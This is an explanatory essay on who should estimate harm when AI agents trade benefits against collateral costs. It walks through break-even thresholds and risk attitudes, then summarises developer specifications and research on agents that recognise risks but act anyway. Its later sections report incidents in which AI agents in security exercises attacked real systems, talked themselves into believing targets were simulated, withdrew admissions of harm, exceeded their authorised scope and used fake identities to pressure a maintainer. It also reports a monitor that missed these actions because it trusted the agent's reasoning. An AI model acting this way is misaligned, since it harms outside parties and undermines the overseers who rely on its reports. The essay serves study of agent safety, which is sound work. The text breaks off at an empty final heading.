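# Who Should Estimate the Harm When an AI Agent Weighs Benefits Against Collateral Costs

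## What a harm-benefit estimate contains and who can supply it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, in pursuit of a task. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) gives the example of online fraud, where a chatbot can give instructions for a phishing campaign and an agent can carry them out. Agents can also cause harm that nobody intends. An agent told to free up disk space may delete the only copy of a contract, and one told to chase unpaid invoices may threaten a customer who has already paid. A collateral cost is harm of this kind, which an action may cause as a side effect of pursuing its goal. Before the agent acts, someone has to judge whether the benefit is worth the risk. People disagree about whether the agent, the organisation that runs it or an outsider should make that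 judgement.

The operator is the organisation or person that deploys the agent and gains from its work. The user instructs the agent in a session and may have to approve its actions; in a company, the user is often one of the operator's employees. A third party is anyone the action may harm who neither ordered it nor gains from it, such as the customer whose contract disappears. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model and so shaped the agent's behaviour before the operator deployed it. Some operators also install a reviewer model, a separate AI model that allows or blocks proposed actions.

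### The parts of the judgment

A harm-benefit estimate states what an action may achieve and damage, and how likely and how large each outcome is. It is a prediction, so events can show it to be wrong. A weight is how much one outcome counts against another, such as whether a dollar that a stranger loses matters as much as a dollar that the operator saves. Choosing a weight is a value judgment, which later events cannot refute. The threshold is the level of estimated harm above which the agent must refuse the action or send it to a higher authority. Authorisation is the decision, by someone entitled to make it, that the action may go ahead. An agent can have the means to act without having authorisation. Kolt quotes the fiduciary-law scholar Tamar Frankel to the effect that people hand over power for narrower purposes than the power could serve. For example, someone may share a password that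 opens a whole server so that the agent can do one task on it.

Suppose an agent tidying a company's storage proposes to delete a folder of old files. Deletion saves 300 dollars in fees, but the company loses 40,000 dollars if someone still needs one of the files. If *p* is the probability that someone does, deletion saves money on average when *p* × 40,000 is less than 300. The break-even probability is therefore 300 / 40,000, or 0.75%.

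The agent estimates *p* at 0.2% because nobody has opened the folder for years. The expected loss is then 80 dollars, well under the saving, so the agent proceeds. A reviewer model estimates *p* at 3% because the folder belongs to the legal department. That raises the expected loss to 1,200 dollars, and the action stops. The two systems use the same sums of money and the same rule for comparing them, and differ only in their estimates of *p*.

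Even in so small a case, different parties are well placed to supply different parts.

| Part | In the example | Who might supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | Fees saved; a needed file lost | The agent, which has seen the folder; the user, who knows what the files are for |
| Probabilities | 0.2% or 3% | The agent, a reviewer model, or records of earlier deletions |
| Severities | 300 and 40,000 dollars | The operator for the saving; whoever relies on the file for the loss |
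| Weights | Whether a customer's dollar counts as much as the operator's | The operator, the developer, the law, or the customers |
| Threshold | 0.75% | The operator's policy or an outside rule |
| Authorisation | Permission to delete | Whoever has rights over the files |

### Error and conflict of interest

A single deletion cannot show whether the agent or the reviewer was right about *p*, since a good forecast can meet with bad luck. A long run of deletions can. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: events given 10% happen about one time in ten. If a calibrated agent says 0.2% before each of 1,000 deletions, about two of them will destroy a file that someone needed. Thirty such losses would mean that the reviewer's 3% was nearer the truth. (Testing estimates of rare harms takes a great many cases, which is a difficulty in its own right.)

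Suppose instead that the operator bears a quarter of the 40,000-dollar loss and its customers bear the rest. The operator's break-even probability rises to 300 / 10,000, or 3%. If the true probability is 1% and everyone knows it, the operator saves 300 dollars and expects to lose 100, for an expected net gain of 200. The customers expect to lose 300 dollars and gain nothing. Together, the parties expect to lose 400 dollars to save 300, but the files are deleted because the operator still gains, even though nobody has misjudged the risk.

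An estimator has a conflict of interest when it gains or loses depending on the answer it gives. Suppose a rule forbids any deletion with a probability of harm above 0.75%, and the operator supplies the figure. If it reports the true 1%, it forgoes an expected gain of 200 dollars that it could keep by reporting 0.7%. Better data would correct an honest agent that said 0.2% when the truth was 3%, but it would not change this operator's report, because the operator already has the right number. Making the operator pay the full 40,000 dollars would remove its reason to understate the probability, but would not fix a badly calibrated agent's estimates.

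It is less clear whether the agent has interests of its own. Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents pursue self-interest, the main source of trouble with human agents. But for-profit companies build these systems, and Kolt doubts that the systems show their users the loyalty that the common law demands of a human agent. Loyalty would not settle the matter, because the legal duty Kolt describes is to act for the benefit of the principal, the party who gave the instructions. In the example above, an agent that served only the operator's interest would delete the files.

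### Why the threshold is a value judgment

The break-even figure of 0.75% assumes that a dollar lost is as bad as a dollar saved is good. If the user thinks a dollar lost is as bad as four dollars saved is good, the break-even falls to 0.1875%. The agent's own estimate of 0.2% then exceeds it, so the deletion stops even though no forecast has changed.

The threshold also depends on what the agent could do instead. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the example of an agent that takes spoken commands. The agent may be 95% sure of each of three things: that the speech was meant for it, who was speaking and what was said. It is then only about 86% sure of all three together. Suppose it could ask a question that always resolves the doubt, but asking has a downside equal to 0.3 times the benefit of a correct action. Then 86% is enough to act without asking only if the harm from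 a wrong action is at most about 1.1 times that benefit. The agent might therefore be justified in playing a song without asking, but not in making a payment.

Some designs use more than one limit. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns agents that rely on stored information, requires an action to meet two conditions. Its expected loss must exceed neither a set ceiling nor the cost of holding back, and the probability of a loss above the ceiling must stay within a separate limit. If the ceiling is 500 dollars and the limit is 0.1%, the file deletion fails because the agent puts the probability of such a loss at 0.2%, even though the expected loss is only 80 dollars. A person has to choose the ceiling and the limit, and the choice reflects how much that person minds rare disasters compared with frequent small losses.

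Even perfectly calibrated estimates would leave a choice to make. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that, under certain assumptions about losses, a cut-off on a calibrated risk score is the best rule for a one-step decision. But agents work through long sequences of steps, and two sequences with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how easy it is to recover. An email sent to the wrong person, for example, may be impossible to take back. In the file example, a backup matters more than a better forecast. If restoring the folder costs 2,000 dollars, the break-even probability rises to 15%, and the deletion would go ahead even with the reviewer's estimate of 3%.

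### Whose attitude to risk

People who agree on the probabilities and on the value of every outcome can still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value a meal at restaurant A at more than twice a meal at restaurant B. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain of getting one at B. Nate tries A and Kate goes to B. They differ in their attitude to risk, which is how much weight they give the possible bad outcome relative to the good one. A break-even calculation in dollars is risk-neutral, but most people are not risk-neutral. In experiments by Holt and Laury that the paper cites, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13% to 29% were risk-neutral.

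An agent that chooses for someone else could defer to the user's attitude toward risk, follow an external standard, or have latitude to use any reasonable attitude, including its developer's. Clatterbuck and colleagues find deference most plausible where the agent represents a person, for example by writing emails in that person's name. The case for deference is weaker where the agent is a tool for getting results, because a cautious saver who picks only safe investments will very probably retire with less.

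The answer also depends on whether one considers a single decision or many. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre with one team and two accidents. The team can save one person for certain at the first accident, or go to the second, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves more people on average, 1.5 against 1, yet many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. The system's designer, however, makes the choice for every case in which it arises. Over 100 independent cases, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for an individual may need to be risk-averse,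 while one acting for designers or regulators should be risk-neutral, and that a designer has to choose between these perspectives before framing the decision.

The same reasoning applies to deleting files. A company that makes 10,000 such deletions a year at a true probability of 0.2% saves 3 million dollars and loses about 800,000, and ordinary bad luck will not turn that into a net loss. But the argument assumes that the cases are independent, and copies of one model may misread the same kind of folder thousands of times. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* cites the flash crashes of markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of what fast, numerous and correlated systems can do. The argument also adds up gains and losses across different people. Thoma notes that expected-utility reasoning ignores how risks fall on individuals, and a customer who loses a contract receives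 none of the 3 million dollars.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when an agent does not know the attitude to risk of the person it is acting for, it should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, a carpool driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but nobody's permission to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts only the harm of exposing people to losses. A client with an over-cautious adviser misses a chance of gains that the client would gladly have taken, and treating that as the lesser harm is already strongly risk-averse. The objection is fair for users, who would have enjoyed the gains. It does not apply to third parties, who by definition get nothing from the action and so miss nothing when the agent refuses. When the agent is cautious on their behalf,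 the operator forgoes the gains, which are 300 dollars in the file example.

An operator who chooses a model also chooses its attitude to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people rate the danger in drone-flying, medical triage and investment tasks and then choose what to do. This let them separate how risky a model rated a situation from how much risk it would accept. Each of five models held nearly the same rank, from cautious to bold, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

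Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even-odds gamble worth ten on average. A risk-neutral model in this test switches to the sure option when it reaches about 9.5 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at about that point whether it was choosing for itself, another AI or a person. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself and about 8 for a person, and Kimi K3 switched at 9.6 for itself and about 7.8 for a person. Several of the near-neutral models also decided realistic scenarios almost entirely by calculation, with little regard for legal or ethical constraints. The gambles all had even odds, so they are weak evidence of how the same models would treat a 0.2% chance of a large loss.

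Operators can change a model's default attitude to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes doing this through prompts or further training, with the target set by surveying the person or company that uses the model. In the file example, the survey would cover the operator, which bears a quarter of the loss, but not the customers who bear the rest.

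## The agent as judge of its own actions

The agent can judge an action before anyone else can, because it proposes the action. It has read the instructions, the files and the results of every earlier step, and it knows its plan, which can matter more than any single step. Moving a folder of contracts into a temporary directory looks harmless to anyone who does not know that the agent will empty the directory two steps later. The agent can also change the plan, for example by making a backup before it deletes anything, while a reviewer may only be able to refuse a bad proposal.

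An agent can also act faster than people can check its actions. One that acts every five seconds takes 5,760 actions in an eight-hour day, and a person who spent 30 seconds checking each one would need 48 hours. The operator can have people check only the dangerous actions, but picking those out requires a rough estimate of each action's harm, and often only software can make that estimate fast enough.

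### What developers ask a model to weigh

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, one of which is minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company did so because models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. OpenAI has fixed those boundaries in advance, but the model has to estimate the harm of actions that fall short of them and do much of the weighing against benefits.

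OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. The previous version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which an agent told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all the files. Under that version, models were supposed to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's wishes, and ask questions where appropriate.

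*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec. Under the new one, a model should check with the user when it expects that the user might not endorse the request on reflection. It can warn someone who is about to send an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone with authority explicitly says otherwise.

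OpenAI has moved the principle that models should control and communicate side effects from the root level, where users cannot override it, to the user level, where they can. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports the AI model Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The root-level boundaries still apply, but within them a user may waive the principle when third parties would bear the loss. In the file example, most of the loss falls on the operator's customers.

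Anthropic's constitution sets out how its Claude models should act and why. The January 2026 version lists considerations for weighing a possible harm, including how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it would affect, whether they have consented to the risk, and how directly Claude would cause it. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless delay, for instance by keeping its choices reversible while it waits for an answer. It thinks the moment before a destructive action is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

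Neither company attaches numbers to these considerations. The developer specifies which kinds of outcome count and sets a few thresholds, while the agent estimates the probabilities and severities and chooses many of the weights. Worked examples could narrow the agent's discretion, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

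Models also do not always follow written guidance. OpenAI's later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100 when the company measured their compliance with the earlier Spec as a whole. OpenAI has said that current models do not yet fully meet the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

An agent can only follow such guidance if it recognises a risk while it is working. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested this with ToolEmu, an environment in which a language model imitates the tools, so that an agent can seem to delete files or transfer money without really doing so. They ran several agents on its 144 tasks, which produced 934 records. Filtering by a model and then by hand left 328 records in which an agent had done something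 risky. The researchers turned each record into three tests:

- In the knowledge test, the model read a general description of the events and said whether the action was risky. In one description, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
- In the identification test, the model answered the same question about the full record, with the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the output of the tools.
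- In the execution test, the researchers cut the record off just before the risky action and had the model continue as the agent. A second model graded the result for safety from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as a pass.

The nine models passed more than 98% of the knowledge tests and an average of 78.2% of the identification tests, but only 13.3% of the execution tests. DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length before answering, spotted 88.4% of the risks in the records but avoided 15.6% of them when acting. The gap between spotting a risk and avoiding it was no smaller in more capable models.

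The researchers built the tests from situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and an agent passed only if it was completely safe, so the 13.3% does not measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. The 98% is also hard to interpret, because every case in the knowledge test was risky and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%.

Tang and colleagues then used the gap to build a safeguard in which a second copy of the same model acted as a verifier. Before each action, the verifier looked for risky steps that the user had not confirmed and sent its criticism to the agent, which then proposed something else. An additional step first rewrote the record as a general description, which made the verifier's task more like the knowledge test. The table shows the share of execution tests that the agents passed with ordinary instructions, with safety guidelines added to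 the instructions, and with the verifier.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | Safety guidelines | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Average of eight models | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

The verifier had no knowledge that the agent lacked, since both were the same model. Much of the agents' trouble must therefore have come from how they used their knowledge in the middle of a task. Ratings of helpfulness stayed close to those with the safety guidelines alone, and in tests with GPT-4o mini a single round of criticism brought most of the benefit. Some of the improvement presumably came from agents that stopped to ask the user, since the verifier objected only to steps without confirmation. That makes the agent safer by giving the user more to do. (Commercial reviewer models rely on the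 same division between acting and checking.)

These models date from 2023 to early 2025, and at least one later model does better. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on the same 144 ToolEmu tasks. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5 averaged 1.78 out of 3 for safety, about twice GPT-4o's 0.89, and was also more helpful. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 1.01, so newer models were not always much safer.

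*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su et al., 2026) tested 21 models in scenarios that contained no malicious instructions or faulty tools. In one, an agent summarises patient records for a hospital that has more patients than it can handle, and proposes sending the records to an external service to save time. Such choices were common across the models, and safety instructions and filters had unstable or limited effects. Models made these choices more often when the scenarios had more realistic detail, much as the 2025 models did worse with full records than with general descriptions. The gap between what models know and what they do has also appeared outside simulations. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

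### Why a correct verdict may not stop the action

A model could recognise a danger and still go ahead for at least two reasons. The information about the danger might fade before the model chooses an action, or it might remain but have little influence on the choice. Better training in recognising harm might help in the first case but do little in the second. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two cases apart in three open models, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2, whose inner workings outsiders can inspect and alter.

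Each scenario gave the model a task, some facts, a policy and a set of simulated tools. In one version, the model judged a proposed action and answered ALLOW or BLOCK. In the other, it chose the next action from a list. The main tests used 60 scenarios in which the proposed action was possible but against the policy. In 16 of the 60, Qwen correctly answered BLOCK in the first version but chose the action in the second. Mistral did so in 35 and Gemma in all 60.

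Information about which cases were safe was still present in the models' internal states while they were choosing. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate safe cases from unsafe ones using a model's internal state while it was judging, then applied the classifier unchanged to the model's state while it was choosing. Given one safe and one unsafe case, the classifier distinguished them correctly at best 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

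The researchers next tested whether the verdict influences the choice of action. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and adding a suitable pattern to it can make a particular output more likely. They found one pattern that made a BLOCK verdict more likely and another, derived from the choice of action, that made the forbidden action less likely. They measured the model's preference by comparing the log-probability it gave the forbidden action with that of the alternatives combined. At equal strength, the verdict pattern had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on this preference as the action pattern.

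In a further experiment, the model gave its verdict and then chose an action in the same sequence. The researchers fixed the written verdict as BLOCK and pushed the internal state behind it further toward BLOCK. The effect on the later choice was not reliably different from that of a random push.

When the researchers wrote BLOCK into the prompt instead of ALLOW, all three models shifted strongly away from the forbidden action. Chen and colleagues suggest that the written word acts as new information for the model, while the internal state that would have produced the word has no such effect. If so, an agent that writes down its verdict and rereads it may behave better than one that only forms the verdict internally. An operator who wants more certainty can have ordinary software refuse the action whenever the written verdict is BLOCK. This check works even if the verdict doesn't influence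 the agent, but it still relies on the verdict being right.

These experiments differ from how agents are used in practice. The three models are much smaller than the leading ones, the tools were simulated, and the researchers scored preferences between listed actions instead of letting the models act. The interventions altered the models' internal state at only one point in the text, so a broader change might carry over better. "Unsafe" meant contrary to a stated policy, so the models did not have to estimate how likely or serious any harm was.

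### Marking one's own work

Software that enforces an agent's verdicts helps only if the agent judges its own proposals fairly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions in different settings. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the other settings, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in its next turn. The action was identical, so any difference in the ratings had to come from the setting. The tests covered software fixes, insecure code that followed planted instructions, and the use of email and other computer tools.

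Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the conversation showed it as their own. The clearest measurement comes from software fixes, because the researchers could run tests to see which ones worked. They scored the ratings by the chance that a randomly chosen working fix was rated higher than a randomly chosen broken one, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the model rated its own fix in the next turn, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response. The share of pairs in the wrong order was about 1 in 100 in the baseline and 11 in 100 in the same-response condition. Most of the drop in score came from inflated ratings of broken fixes.

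That figure measures whether code works. The harmful actions had no equally objective answer, but the ratings of harm moved in the same direction. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that followed planted instructions when the code was their own. In a simulation with confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

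Khullar and colleagues found that letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the risk of code did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model that it had written the code also made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias depended on the model's work appearing as its own turn in the conversation.

The effect was also strongest for work the model had actually produced. When a model rated another model's fixes, the score stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as the rating model's own. A developer who tests an agent's self-assessment on stock examples could therefore measure excellent accuracy but get much worse results in use.

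A fairly simple remedy is to copy the record and the proposed action into a new conversation and ask for the rating there. The verifier that Tang and colleagues built from the same model also judged actions separately from the agent. This takes extra computation because the model has to read the record again, but the judge can keep most of the context that made the agent an attractive estimator, or at least the part that appears in the record. How much the bias matters over hours of work is less certain, since the experiments used short, simple tasks.

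### Permission to stop

An agent that doubts its own estimate could also give up the task, which Bonagiri and colleagues call quitting. In their example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but the request leaves unclear which person is meant. An agent that carries on may give a stranger access, while one that can quit stops and asks. All their tasks involved a harmless request that left out something important.

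The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, the second said the agent could quit at any time, and the third said it must quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Across 12 models, the option to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. The explicit rules raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents strongly tend to finish the task unless firmly instructed to put safety first.

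The improvement varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5 started out safer and rose from 1.78 to 2.11 while quitting only 12%. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the explicit rules and became slightly less safe, so the method depends on whether the agent follows it.

The small loss of helpfulness probably makes the rules look better than they are. Every task contained a hidden risk, so the result does not show how often the same rules would make an agent abandon harmless work. The agents were also not very helpful on these tasks to begin with. Most models scored about 1 out of 3 or less, and Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mainly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. Taken literally, a rule to stop whenever negative consequences are possible sets the threshold at zero, and would rule out deleting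 the old files even at a 0.2% probability of harm.

A researcher with no knowledge of the test wrote the explicit rules, and the agents only had to decide whether a situation met them. Most of the gain therefore came from having the agent estimate the risk and a person set the threshold. Someone also has to handle the tasks that the agent gives up, which for Claude Sonnet 4 were nearly three in four.

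## How one agent's harm estimate went wrong during a task

Most of the experiments described so far used short tasks and simulated tools. In 2026, an agent made similar errors over many hours and on real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computers during security exercises. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions while repeatedly describing the systems around it as simulated in its written reasoning.

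The exercise asked the agent to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company's network. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a way to reach the internet, which the agent found within about 30 actions. The instructions didn't list the systems it was allowed to touch. The model also ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic ships with its released models, as is normal in such exercises.

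The agent published malicious software in a public repository and waited for the fictional company to install it. Instead, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that routinely test new software, but one of them leaked login details, which the agent used to enter a real firm's live database.

The plan would have harmed nobody in a closed simulation, so the harm estimate depended almost entirely on the probability that the systems were real. The agent's values were not obviously at fault, since at one point it wrote that the repository seemed real and that uploading malicious software to the real one would not be acceptable. One action later, it decided that it was probably in a simulation after all and continued.

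Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively in ways that favour justifying one's actions, and to recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. Biased reasoning distorts the agent's harm estimate, while a reckless agent may go ahead despite a sound estimate.

### A low estimate in spite of the evidence

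The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system by showing each tool output from the session to a fresh instance of the model, without the rest of the record. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the session, the agent clearly treated the output as real in about 1% of its steps. It treated the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in the other 27%.

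The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because the fresh instances had to answer a direct question, while the researchers could only classify what the agent happened to write. But when the agent took a position, it chose the simulation more than 98% of the time. It was the same model as the fresh instances, so it had the knowledge to do better. Something like self-attribution bias seems to have also affected its view of the outside world.

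Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the agent whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might peaked at about 88% around action 70, shortly after the agent had settled on its plan. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the software around action 1,400, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating. An operator would have received a much better answer by asking about the risk when the agent chose the plan than by waiting until it was about to carry the plan out.

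Acknowledgement of possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described their question as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, but it makes it harder for an operator to rely on an agent's estimate of the probability of harm.

In one exchange, the agent put the chance that its target was real at 5%. The researchers reminded it that it had ruled out taking this step against a real target and asked why it was proceeding. The agent called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less, although it had learned nothing new about the target. Even 1% is higher than the 0.75% break-even in the file example, where the harm was a lost document rather than a break-in. The agent also argued that its next step, registering an account, was harmless in itself. That was true, but the account was part of a plan to publish malicious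 software.

The exchange was fairly typical. When the agent had admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

AI graders classified most of these answers, and the researchers could not check them all by hand. Anthropic therefore trusts the differences between conditions more than any single percentage. The drop from 88% to 15% is too large to be explained by a modest grading error.

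### Evidence that changed the words but not the actions

The researchers next went back to moments before the agent had done any harm, edited the evidence it saw and let the model continue. Just before it committed to its plan, they added signs of a real system, such as genuine security certificates. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If the estimate had been guiding the action, the second share should have fallen.

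The model never uploaded the software by its original route when a single, blunter line of output identified the host as live on the public internet and not an emulation. In 22% of continuations, however, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing, which is safe only if it can tell a simulated system from a real one.

In effect, the agent kept going until something proved that its target was real. The security firm whose database it entered would presumably have wanted the opposite rule, that the agent do nothing until it had proof the target was simulated. Choosing between these rules is a value judgment about who should bear the risk when the agent is unsure, and the agent showed no sign of noticing that it had made this judgment.

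Anthropic also tried reminding the agent that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The agent stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one more turn of its own work, and 40% after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the agent's own activity gives it momentum. A limit stated at the start of a long session may have little effect by the time it matters, which is a reason to enforce it in software at each action.

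It is unclear whether the agent believed what it wrote. Anthropic used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the agent explicitly described a simulation, the tools produced descriptions of a real environment. But such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the agent was less certain than it claimed.

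### A monitor that believed the agent

Anthropic has an AI monitor that reviews records of agents' reasoning and actions after the agents have done their work. When Anthropic tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. When the monitor saw only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%.

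A second estimate is useful to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. An estimator that relies on the agent's judgment of whether a target is real has in effect copied the agent's probability, so its agreement only looks like independent confirmation. A manager who approves an action after reading the agent's own summary is in much the same position. Anthropic also relied on Claude's account at first. Its July report on the incidents said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs solely on the basis of what Claude had said.

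Some reviewers avoid the problem by not reading the agent's reasoning, but this can discard useful evidence. In another of the four incidents, an unreleased research model broke into an outside company's systems. The same monitor would have caught the break-in, but probably only because the model noticed the harm and wrote about it. An estimator could reasonably take an agent's admissions of harm seriously while giving its reassurances very little weight.

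### Permission and a way to stop

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when tasked with breaking into a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 actions without success, it found a real company with a nearly identical name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user records and deleted an account.

When researchers asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. But it conceded every time that it had no authorisation when they asked who had given it and whether it covered a real company's systems. Asked what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise, an estimate that should have made it stop sooner.

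Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference, since Opus 4.7 already accepted that. A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the site from about 69% to 23%, and the share in which it tried to alter data, get around a login or scan the site from 21% to 2%. A firmer note from the operator stopped all contact. Opus 4.7 had been inferring that it had permission because it could reach the site, but only the company could give permission. A plain refusal corrected this without improving the model's estimate of harm.

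The research model took more care than the other two, at least at first. After its assigned target shut down, it ran tests and reasoned at length about whether the internet it could reach was real. It still reached the wrong answer, and did again in 75% of replays, so instructing an agent to think harder about a risk may not be enough. But when the researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. As in the experiments on quitting, an agent with a legitimate way to stop had less reason to reach a convenient estimate.

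### A second incident with Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of which were by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

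Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas Anthropic's exercise was connected to the internet by mistake. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in these and other companies' incidents.

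Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the AISI incident with simulated tools. Long sessions exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers stopped the replay just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and inserted up to 16 clarifications into this summary, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

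After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. As in the ALLOW-or-BLOCK experiments, the model could give the right verdict when asked and still not act on it.

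Five other models also often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. That result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they had no access to the details of that training.

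They also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was simulated, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 34% it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so its target had to be part of the exercise. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. All the bad arguments favoured continuing, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have favoured stopping, so averaging more answers from the same model would not have removed the error.

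### Whether newer models do better

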